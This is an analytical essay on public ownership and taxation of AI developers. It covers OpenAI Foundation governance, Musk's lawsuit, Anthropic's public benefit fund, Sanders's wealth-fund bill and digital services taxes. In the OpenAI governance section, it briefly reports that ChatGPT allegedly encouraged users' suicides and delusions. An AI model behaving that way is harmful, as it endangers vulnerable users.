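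### Whether the charity is really in control

The Foundation's main power is to dismiss the company's directors, but when the restructuring took effect, all eight of them also sat on the Foundation's board. Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who was not also a company director. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the plan, pointed out that this overlap undermines the Foundation's power, because directors who thought the company was neglecting its mission would have to dismiss themselves.

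Watchdog groups found that three directors ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or could benefit from its commercial activity, which may give them another reason to favour the company. The California agreement requires a majority of independent directors, but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* warned that the for-profit company could end up making the decisions in practice.

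The attorneys general foresaw part of this problem and required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in sitting only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined its board, which may meet this requirement. Two such directors can ask awkward questions and alert the authorities, but they cannot outvote the rest of the board.

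Jennings defends the settlement, saying that it gives the safety mission priority throughout OpenAI and that she and Bonta will keep holding the company to its duties. Todor Markov, another former employee, thinks the overlap between the boards matters less than it seems, because the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. The two officials had already shown some willingness to do so. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged users' suicides and delusions, they wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it.

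The settlement is a clear improvement on OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, but it looks much worse than what the charity already had. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board could in theory put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, whereas the company's directors now have to ignore shareholders' interests only on safety and security. Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. The attorneys general could have demanded that proof in court, but they would have risked losing the case or damaging one of California's most important companies.

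### Musk's lawsuit

Members of the public are the charity's beneficiaries, but they generally cannot sue to enforce its mission, so Hedley and his allies could only write open letters urging the attorneys general to act. Musk had a better claim to standing because he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity". He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

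On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, because he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. His company xAI has also been pursuing an appeal against OpenAI in a separate case about trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

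The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets or how far a donor can go in enforcing a charity's mission. Gonzalez Rogers had said earlier that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, so a donor's lawsuit was at least a serious threat. But Musk had to establish his right to sue, meet the deadlines for private claims, and answer OpenAI's accusation that he wanted to sabotage a competitor. Jennings and Bonta's authority came from their office, so they did not need to have donated to OpenAI.

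### What the Foundation has paid out

The Foundation is now the largest American charity by estimated assets. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year-end, up from $7.6 million in 2024.

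Its giving has grown quickly since then. The Foundation had pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and for protection against AI's risks, with no deadline. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion that year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

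American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity, as the legal scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* If the rule applied to the whole $167 billion, the Foundation would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year. The Foundation has reasons to wait, since OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange and, if they keep rising, it can give away more later. But the attorneys general did not set a deadline for that giving.

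The OpenAI Foundation is meant to benefit "all of humanity", and its medical research could help people anywhere, but some of its early grants have gone only to groups in the United States. In October 2026 it awarded $50 million to 163 organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C. (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Obsolete had predicted that the Foundation's money would mostly buy OpenAI's services for groups that could make trouble for the company. These grants don't fit that prediction well, because the recipients may spend them as they like and use any company's tools, or none.

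Other outsiders can do what Jennings and Bonta did only if the developer began as a charity. Google and Anthropic began as companies, so they had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is a poor substitute because its directors decide for themselves how much weight to give the public's interests. Founders of future developers can avoid this kind of intervention by registering a company from the start.

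## Public stakes in AI companies

Delaware and California could protect OpenAI's charity because it already had a stake in the company. At a developer that began as a company, the public has to acquire a stake first. The company might set up a fund for the public's benefit, give shares to the government as part of a bargain, surrender them under a new law, or sell them. Shares can be valuable even while a developer is losing money. Investors valued Anthropic, for example, at more than $1 trillion in November. The routes differ mainly in who controls the shares and what the developer gets in return.

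### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Eight days later, it publicly filed to list its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

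The size of the gift depends on which shares Anthropic counts. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* takes two totals from the final prospectus, which set out the terms of the share sale. Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding, or about 18.14 billion including employees' options and other promised shares. At the initial public offering (IPO) price of $83, 5 per cent is worth about $55 billion using the smaller total and $75 billion using the larger. The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the same price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

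The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. If Anthropic divided $75 billion equally, each American would get about $220, or each person in the world about $9. The same money would give a million displaced workers $75,000 each. But Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told the newspaper that it may be hard to identify the people AI has affected.

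The board may also add another 2 per cent of the shares to the fund's stake for every 50 per cent increase in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion, roughly the company's value at the IPO with all promised shares included, and the value triples to $4.5 trillion. If each increase is measured from the baseline, it equals $750 billion, so Anthropic has completed four and the fund could hold 13 per cent, worth $585 billion. If each increase is measured from the previous one, the thresholds are $2.25 trillion, about $3.4 trillion and about $5.1 trillion, so Anthropic has passed only two and the fund could hold 9 per cent, worth $405 billion.

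| Anthropic's value compared with the baseline | Largest stake if each step is half the baseline | Largest stake if each step is 50% above the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

Under the first method, the fund would own 101 per cent of the company at 25 times the baseline, so Anthropic would have to add a limit or use the second method. If the baseline were the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, the company would already have completed one step by the IPO. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund, Sultan and Shah noted in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, but it promised more detail in the following months. Anthropic would also have to say whether money from selling new shares counts, since this raises the company's total value without making existing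 shares worth more.

The board would decide whether to make each of these increases. If it never added shares, the fund would still have a 5 per cent stake after the value tripled, and that stake would be worth $225 billion. A Windfall Clause would also take a larger share from a more successful developer, but the directors would have to pay it.

### Who decides how the fund spends its money

The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Unlike a private foundation, an LLC has no minimum annual payout and need not publish its tax returns. Anthropic says it chose this form so that the fund can switch between different kinds of giving. According to Wolfolds, the trade-off is that the company keeps control of decisions and transparency is voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does.

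Anthropic owns the fund, so committing the shares does not yet cost its investors anything. If outside investors hold 95 of a company's 100 shares and a subsidiary holds the other 5, the investors together own the whole company, including the subsidiary and its 5 shares. They become poorer only when the subsidiary gives shares or money to someone else. The OpenAI Foundation's shares, by contrast, belong to a separate charity.

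Shareholders also had to approve the fund. When Anthropic filed for its IPO in late October, the vote was due to take place after the listing, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*. After the listing, WFTV still described the 5 per cent as something Anthropic planned to dedicate. The co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and each of them has one vote on how to use it. A simple majority of the seven usually decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so in an ordinary vote four of them could approve the fund even if every other shareholder objected.

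Anthropic's board would ultimately control the fund. Zinner (2026), citing the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors. The long-term benefit trust chooses the other four. It has up to five trustees, whom Anthropic describes as independent and financially disinterested. The trustees choose their own successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

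This arrangement protects the fund from investors who want to keep the money, and the trustees might choose directors who take the fund seriously. But the intended recipients, such as displaced workers and health ministries, have no say, even in choosing the trustees.

### Who can take Anthropic to court

As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must also include in that balance the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A displaced worker might therefore seem to have a claim.

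Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent.

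Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring. At the May valuation, 2 per cent of the company was worth about $19 billion. At the IPO price, about 24,100 shares were worth $2 million. A charity could buy that many shares to sue, or 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together.

Winning would be much harder. Directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and make one that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that gave away nothing for five years could say it expected the shares to rise. According to a legal source quoted by the blogger jeanne-s, there was no known reported case in which a shareholder had successfully sued to protect a company's public mission. A shareholder who won would usually have sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Anthropic rather than to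 the people the fund was supposed to help.

A contract could fill this gap. If Anthropic promised a named charity a fixed part of the fund every year, the charity could sue for the money, as the distributor could under a Windfall Clause. Without an enforceable promise like this, the fund is a statement of intent, though the people behind it may well be sincere. Critics of the fund told the Associated Press that AI companies use such pledges to buy goodwill from a worried public.

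### A stake for the government

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). OpenAI has also reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of the company. At its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. President Trump has shown interest in the government owning part of AI companies and said that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public".

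The US government can accept such a stake without paying for it or persuading Congress to seize it, but the company has to want something from the government. Two deals from August 2025 show what the government could get from technology companies in that position.

In the first, the government took a stake of about 9.9 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, all of it money that Intel had already won through grants and a defence programme but had not yet received. Before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government bought at $20.47 a share, below the market price, and by the end of the year the shares traded far higher.

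The Intel deal was cheap for taxpayers, but the government also made concessions. According to Intel's announcement, the government gave up its rights under an earlier $2.2 billion grant to share in profits and to reclaim the money if Intel broke the conditions. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors in most cases. The Treasury has a paper gain on the shares, but citizens have received no payments.

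The second deal concerned chips for China. Nvidia and AMD needed export licences to sell certain AI chips there, and agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the deal's legal basis was doubtful. Weeks later Nvidia's finance chief said the government had not yet published a rule to implement the deal. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were discouraging local companies from buying the chips. When Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, he asked for 25 per cent. The government then collected its share through a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China, which avoids labelling the charge an export tax.

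In both cases the government controlled something the company could not easily get elsewhere, which was federal grants for Intel and export licences for Nvidia. OpenAI also depends on the government for things such as federal contracts and permission to export its technology, so the government could plausibly negotiate a stake larger than 5 per cent. This dependence also makes the word "gift" misleading, because a company that volunteers $62.5 billion of shares may reasonably expect favourable treatment.

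People in other countries have no claim on a stake held by the American government. OpenAI's proposal refers to citizens, and Congress would be unlikely to send the dividends abroad.

### Sanders's bill to take half

Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A government fund would hold the shares and pay out 5 per cent of their average value each year. Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

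That is $1,000 a year, despite the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Monthly payments of that size would cost about $4 trillion a year and empty the fund in less than two years. Even the annual payments would use nearly all of the $350 billion. Sanders also promises money for housing, education and health care, which would have to come from future growth in the companies' value.

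According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, each company would issue new shares until the Treasury owned half the company. Anthropic, with 13.22 billion shares outstanding, would have to create another 13.22 billion and give them to the government. Existing investors would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

The bill would also give the government power over the companies. A seven-person commission, with no more than four members from the same party, would vote the government's shares and appoint directors in proportion to the size of the stake. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that harm Americans. The bill would override limits in corporate charters, so Anthropic's founders could not rely on their special share to outvote the commission. Commissioners would have to sell their own investments in the companies,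 according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*.

Many companies besides AI developers would lose half their shares or have to split up. The tax's threshold is $200 million a year. The Associated Press describes this as AI sales, while Reason describes it as gross receipts, meaning all the money a company takes in. Reason lists Tesla, Nvidia and Dell among the companies the tax would cover. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them.

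#### The constitutional problem

Opponents could challenge the bill under two parts of the Constitution. One requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. If judges treated a tax on shares as a direct tax on property, the bill could not work, because Mississippi would have to contribute as much per resident as California, where most of the big developers are.

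Supporters might call the measure a tax on running an AI business. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation. But that tax was 1 per cent of income, far less than half of a company. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the court upheld a tax on shareholders in foreign companies and expressly left open whether Congress can tax people's wealth.

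The other challenge would rest on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property for public use. Courts seldom treat a tax as a taking, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation to raisin growers it had required to hand over part of their crop. Shares that come with votes and board seats look more like the raisins than like an ordinary tax payment. The government could answer that it would be getting newly created shares and that investors would keep the ones they had. If it lost, it would have to pay $7 trillion for the stake.

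#### The effect on investment

A tax on what a company is already worth does not change the return on its next data centre. In theory, a government could therefore take a half stake in every developer once without discouraging later investment, if investors believed that it would never do so again. Sanders's bill would make this hard to believe, because it lets the government tax shares that a company issues later to keep the public's stake at half.

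Suppose a company that is already half owned by the government wants to build a $10 billion data centre, which would add $15 billion to the company's value. It sells $10 billion of new shares to private investors and has to give the government the same number of shares for free. The government gets half of the added value, $7.5 billion. The other $7.5 billion is less than the $10 billion the new investors put in, so the original private shareholders lose $2.5 billion. They would refuse to build the data centre, even though it is worth 50 per cent more than it costs. Under this rule, a project funded with new shares has to be worth more than twice its cost for the original private shareholders to gain from it.

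The company could borrow instead, but young developers with large losses often cannot borrow enough. They would also reach the threshold early. Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, by Bercea's account. Its investors would have had to finance that loss knowing that the government would own half of whatever resulted.

The bill could also shrink the fund. Reason points out that the $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, which the bill would probably lower. If prices fell by 40 per cent, the annual payment would drop to about $610.

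#### What Sanders answers

Sanders defends the transfer by arguing that tens of millions of people produced the work that developers used to train their models, so the public should share in the wealth. This argument supports giving the public a share, but it doesn't explain why that share should be half. It also applies better to Anthropic and OpenAI than to Dell, which sells computers.

He told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who had come to depend on the payments would lose income if the bubble burst. Pension funds that already owned AI shares would also lose, because the transfer would halve their stake in each company on the first day.

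Sanders's main precedents are the funds of Alaska and Norway. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) objects that both grew out of oil and gas revenue, and that Alaska's payments fluctuate as politicians divert money to the state's budget. The first objection matters more for developers, because Alaska and Norway took a share of income from resources on land and seabed they controlled, mostly under terms that oil companies knew before they drilled. Sanders would take half of companies that investors have already paid for. The precedents still show that a public fund can last for decades and, in Alaska's case, pay residents directly.

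#### Whether it could pass

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections improves the bill's chances only slightly. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so Sanders would have to introduce his again. Trump can veto it until January 2029, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. He likes the idea of a public stake, but the Intel deal suggests he would rather negotiate one than sign a law that creates an independent commission with board seats. Many Democrats would also hesitate to vote for a public stake of half of Nvidia.

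The bill may still affect what developers offer voluntarily. For Anthropic's shareholders, giving away 5 per cent to avoid losing 50 per cent would be worth it if it lowered the chance of that loss by more than 10 percentage points. No voluntary fund is likely to influence Congress that much. Fear of this bill is therefore a poor explanation for the Anthropic fund, though fear of many possible taxes and rules together might be a better one.

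### Buying a stake

Governments and pension funds can also buy shares like any other investor. Abu Dhabi set up the technology investor MGX in 2024, with the state-owned fund Mubadala as a founding partner. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round that October. In February 2026, it helped lead a round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By the IPO nine months later, Anthropic's valuation had roughly quadrupled, although new shares accounted for part of the increase.

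MGX obtained this without a threat because developers wanted its money. Such an investor may also gain some influence. In a July 2025 message to staff that WIRED obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that Gulf investors could gain soft power by implicitly promising to invest again. He still favoured taking the money, and wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

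Investors who fund a developer have less influence over it once it can raise money on the stock market. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in its IPO, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. Its spending commitments are far larger, at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. But no single public investor is likely to provide enough of that money to dictate terms.

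Buying shares also brings little formal power. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither can vote on general matters. Ordinary investors can, but their shares together carry only 49.9 per cent of the votes. The suppliers are protected mainly by their contracts, which set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. A public investor could try to negotiate contract terms too, such as cheap access to Claude for its hospitals, and would probably gain more from them than from a few votes.

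American pension funds can now buy Anthropic shares on the stock market, and many will do so automatically, because funds that track an index have to buy the companies in it. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, expected Anthropic to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, so for now pension funds can invest in it only through private deals.

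A pension fund spreads ownership much more widely than MGX does, but its members may not get the gains they expect. Most American teachers and police officers have pensions that depend on their salary and years of service. If Anthropic's shares rise sharply, their pensions stay the same and the state or city that employs them can contribute less, so taxpayers receive much of the benefit. Roughly four in ten American adults own no shares, even through a retirement account, according to Gallup's surveys.

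Unlike the Public Benefit Fund's intended recipients, a large pension fund could sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, because it will easily own $2 million of the company's shares, which is enough to bring such a suit. But its trustees must act in its members' financial interest, so they would need to show why a lawsuit that might reduce profits was good for pensioners.

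The obvious drawback of buying is the price. Investors who bought Anthropic at its first trade on 19 November paid $111.50 a share, and by the end of the next day the shares had fallen about 20 per cent, to $88.91. Early investors had already collected the gains from the company's first five years. Poor countries cannot afford a significant stake. Five per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares cost about $55 billion at the IPO price, well over a third of Kenya's annual GDP.

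### Does a government go easy on its own investment?

Critics of public ownership worry that a government that owns part of an AI developer will regulate it less strictly, because safety measures that reduce the developer's profit would also cost the government money. The worry is reasonable, but the government already has a similar conflict because it taxes profits. The federal government takes 21 cents of every extra dollar of a company's taxable profit. The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered would raise the government's total share only slightly, to about 25 cents, while the 50 per cent stake in Sanders's bill would raise it to about 60 cents.

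The measure leaves out politics. Everyone can see a company's share price, while its taxes are pooled with other revenue in the general budget. A president who has boasted about the profit on a stake will not want a regulator to halve it. Annual payments would give voters a similar interest in protecting the stake's value. If a pause in training cut the value of Sanders's fund by a fifth, each family of four would eventually lose about $800 a year and would know to blame whoever ordered the pause.

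Research on publicly owned facilities supports the critics. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under two American environmental laws and found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. This was partly because regulators struggle to discipline another branch of government. Local governments owned these facilities outright, so a small stake without votes would create a much weaker version of the problem.

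The chip deals are closer to AI and more troubling. The United States restricted chip exports to China for national security reasons, then charged companies for permission to sell. The payment may not have caused the policy change, since the government told Nvidia in July 2025 that it would grant the licences, weeks before the 15 per cent arrangement became public. But once the government earns money from each chip, it has a reason unrelated to security to approve the next sale.

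Public ownership could also make control of AI companies stricter. Sanders's commission would have the power to stop a dangerous release from inside the company, without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law. But it would also manage the fund that pays every American, so it would have to weigh the danger of a release against any loss to those payments.

Norway avoids much of this conflict because its fund invests only abroad, away from the companies Norway regulates most closely, and may not own more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any company. An American fund could not invest only abroad and still own shares in American AI developers. It could, however, hold small, non-voting stakes in many companies and leave safety decisions to an agency whose budget does not depend on share prices. The public would then give up the direct influence over developers that Sanders considers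 essential.

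## Taxing AI companies from abroad

Congress could try to make Anthropic issue new shares to the US Treasury, as Senator Sanders proposes, because Anthropic is an American company, but the French parliament could not do the same for France. Most countries are in France's position or a weaker one, since their residents buy AI services from developers whose offices, chips and owners are elsewhere. These countries can still tax activity inside their borders, which is mainly sales.

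### Why a profit tax brings in so little

Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. A developer can sell subscriptions over the internet without one. If it opens a local office anyway, it can arrange for the office to earn very little.

Suppose an American developer sells $1 billion of subscriptions a year in France. A subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the rights to the software and signs the contracts with customers. The developer's Paris office only promotes the product, and the subsidiary covers the office's costs of $20 million and adds 5 per cent. The office's taxable profit is therefore $1 million, so at a rate of 25 per cent France collects $250,000. The rest of the profit is recorded in the low-tax country. This is called profit shifting. Irwin, Wu and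 Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, expect AI developers to use the same methods as older internet companies, which also load their businesses in high-tax countries with debt to reduce their taxable profits.

A digital services tax applies to revenue from local users, so it avoids the argument about where the profit arose. A 3 per cent tax on the same $1 billion would bring in $30 million. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that France has charged that rate since 2019 to companies with more than €25 million of digital revenue in France and €750 million worldwide. But these taxes mostly cover advertising and online marketplaces, so a developer that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions largely escapes them. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options for American policymakers,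 lists a tax on AI revenue separately from a digital services tax.

A tax on revenue also reaches developers that make no profit. This is its main attraction for a country that wants a share, because the profits may be years away and will probably be recorded in another country. A 3 per cent tax in every country would have cost Anthropic about $1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and nearly doubled its operating loss. The German weekly Junge Freiheit, which opposes such a tax, considers taxing unprofitable companies a basic flaw (Junge Freiheit's *Darum wäre eine Steuer auf KI-Umsätze problematisch*).

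### The deal that was meant to replace these taxes

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a two-part tax reform through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The first part, Pillar One, would have let the countries where customers live tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals, wherever the companies recorded them. It would have covered companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent. Countries would have divided a quarter of the profit above that margin according to sales.

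A company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit would have $20 billion of profit above a 10 per cent margin. A quarter of that, $5 billion, would be shared among countries according to sales. A country with 2 per cent of the company's sales could tax $100 million and collect $25 million at a 25 per cent rate. A 3 per cent digital services tax on the same sales would raise $60 million. Countries with such taxes had promised to drop them, so some would have accepted less money to avoid a dispute with the United States. A developer with losses would have owed nothing under the profit formula.

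The treaty could not take effect without the United States, because so many of the companies it covered were based there. President Trump pulled out of the negotiations in January 2025, in the first week of his second term, and called the deal discriminatory, according to Interfax's *Трамп поручил расследовать действия ЕС в отношении технологических компаний США*. Many poorer countries now hope for more from a United Nations tax convention due in 2027, but the United States has left those talks too.

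The other part, Pillar Two, is a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinational groups. If a group pays less than that on its profits in a country, that country can collect the difference. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates. In 2025 the United States wanted its own companies exempted. A budget bill in Congress contained a so-called "revenge tax" aimed at countries with digital services taxes (Ta Nea's *Με φόρο 10% στις μεγάλες πλατφόρμες, απαντά η Γερμανία στις ΗΠΑ* (2025)). In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from collection by the parent's home country and by third countries, and Congress dropped the revenge tax.

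The OECD published the resulting "side-by-side" package in January 2026. Britain is now writing it into law, effective from the start of this year, according to *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Oh, Carli and Brown, 2026).

The exemption matters less than it might seem for a country that has only users. Countries can still top up the tax on profits that American groups record within their borders. The rule for third countries would have divided the money by employees and physical assets, so a country with millions of ChatGPT subscribers and no OpenAI staff would have received nothing anyway.

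### Countries that gave in and countries that did not

On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 per cent digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would abolish the tax. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, had been due on 30 June. The parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent, and in October he ended the talks again because of a television advertisement.

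India withdrew its digital taxes more slowly. One News Page's *U.S. Imposes Tariffs on Six Countries Over Digital Taxes* reports that in 2021 the United States imposed 25 per cent tariffs on goods from India and five other countries over such taxes, then suspended the tariffs for 180 days to allow negotiations. India abolished its 2 per cent levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and its 6 per cent levy on online advertising in April 2025, while seeking a trade deal with Trump. By the end of August 2025, many Indian goods faced American tariffs of 50 per cent, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil.

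Five European countries kept their taxes. The revenue figures below come from *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (Wham, 2026), a statement by an American technology lobby group that wants the taxes abolished.

| Country | Main rate | Receipts in 2025 | Receipts per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | $1.25 billion | about $18 |
| France | 3% | $875 million | about $13 |
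| Italy | 3% | $720 million | about $12 |
| Spain | 3% | $463 million | about $9 |
| Austria | 5% | $155 million | about $17 |

US threats over digital services taxes grew during 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine. The United States buys 21 per cent of France's wine and spirits exports, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax* (2026). On 26 June he extended the threat to "any and all Goods" from any country that imposes a digital services tax (CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*).

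President Macron refused to drop the French tax, and French lawmakers proposed doubling it. Britain signalled in August that it might reconsider its own tax after the Trump administration said its tariff threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The headline measures of Britain's October budget, as summarised in *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Amdor, Brown and colleagues, 2026), include no change to the tax.

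Trump's threats also now take longer to carry out. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and his administration has turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains that Section 301 requires an investigation, public comments and a hearing. In July Trump announced such an investigation into the European Union's treatment of American technology companies, which could still lead to tariffs.

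On 25 November the US administration proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies over industrial overcapacity. The rate for the European Union, where four members still have digital taxes, would be 15 per cent. India, which abolished its levies, would face 25 per cent, or 17 per cent if it signs a trade agreement. Britain is not on the list. Overcapacity is a separate complaint, so the rates do not show that countries can keep digital taxes without retaliation, but they do suggest that abolishing one earns little lasting goodwill.

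Dependence on American customers probably explains much of the difference between Canada and France. Canada sends roughly three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while France sends less than a tenth. France also belongs to the European Union, which can retaliate with its own tariffs.

### What retaliation does to the sum

A hypothetical country buys $10 billion of foreign AI services a year and raises $300 million by taxing them at 3 per cent. It exports $20 billion of goods to the United States, which responds with a 25 per cent tariff on all of them. American buyers then cut their purchases by 30 per cent, or $6 billion. The country loses less than this because some of the workers and materials can be used elsewhere. If it loses 20 cents on each dollar of lost sales, the cost is $1.2 billion. Exporters also lower their prices by 5 per cent to keep the remaining $14 billion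 of sales, which costs another $700 million.

The total cost, $1.9 billion, is more than six times the revenue. A government that cared only about the money would introduce the tax only if it thought the chance of this tariff was below about 16 per cent.

The country should keep the tax if the American response is milder. In 2021 American officials designed their tariffs to collect about as much as the digital taxes cost American companies. To match a tax that raised $300 million, they would put a 25 per cent tariff on $1.2 billion of the country's exports. On the same assumptions, this would cost the country about $114 million, less than the tax raises. Trump's threat is effective because it is far out of proportion to the tax, but it would weaken if AI sales grew. At $100 billion of sales, a 3 per cent tax would raise $3 billion, which is more than even the broad tariff would cost the country.

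This assumes that the foreign companies bear the tax, but they have often passed it on. When Austria introduced its 5 per cent tax on online advertising, Google added 5 per cent to its customers' bills, and Amazon charged sellers for the French tax, according to Junge Freiheit. Since July 2026, Meta has charged advertisers in France, Italy and Spain extra fees of 2 to 5 per cent to offset the taxes there (Mediasat, *French lawmakers vote for a per-gigabyte internet traffic tax*, 2026). If developers recovered two thirds of the tax in the example from local customers, the country as a whole would gain only $100 million. The tax would then be worth the risk only if the chance of the broad tariff were about 5 per cent or less.

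A government can charge ordinary value added tax on foreign digital services with less risk of a trade war. Ukraine collected 10.6 billion hryvnias (about $250 million) this way in the first nine months of 2025. The money is useful, but most of it comes from the country's own residents rather than from the developers' gains.

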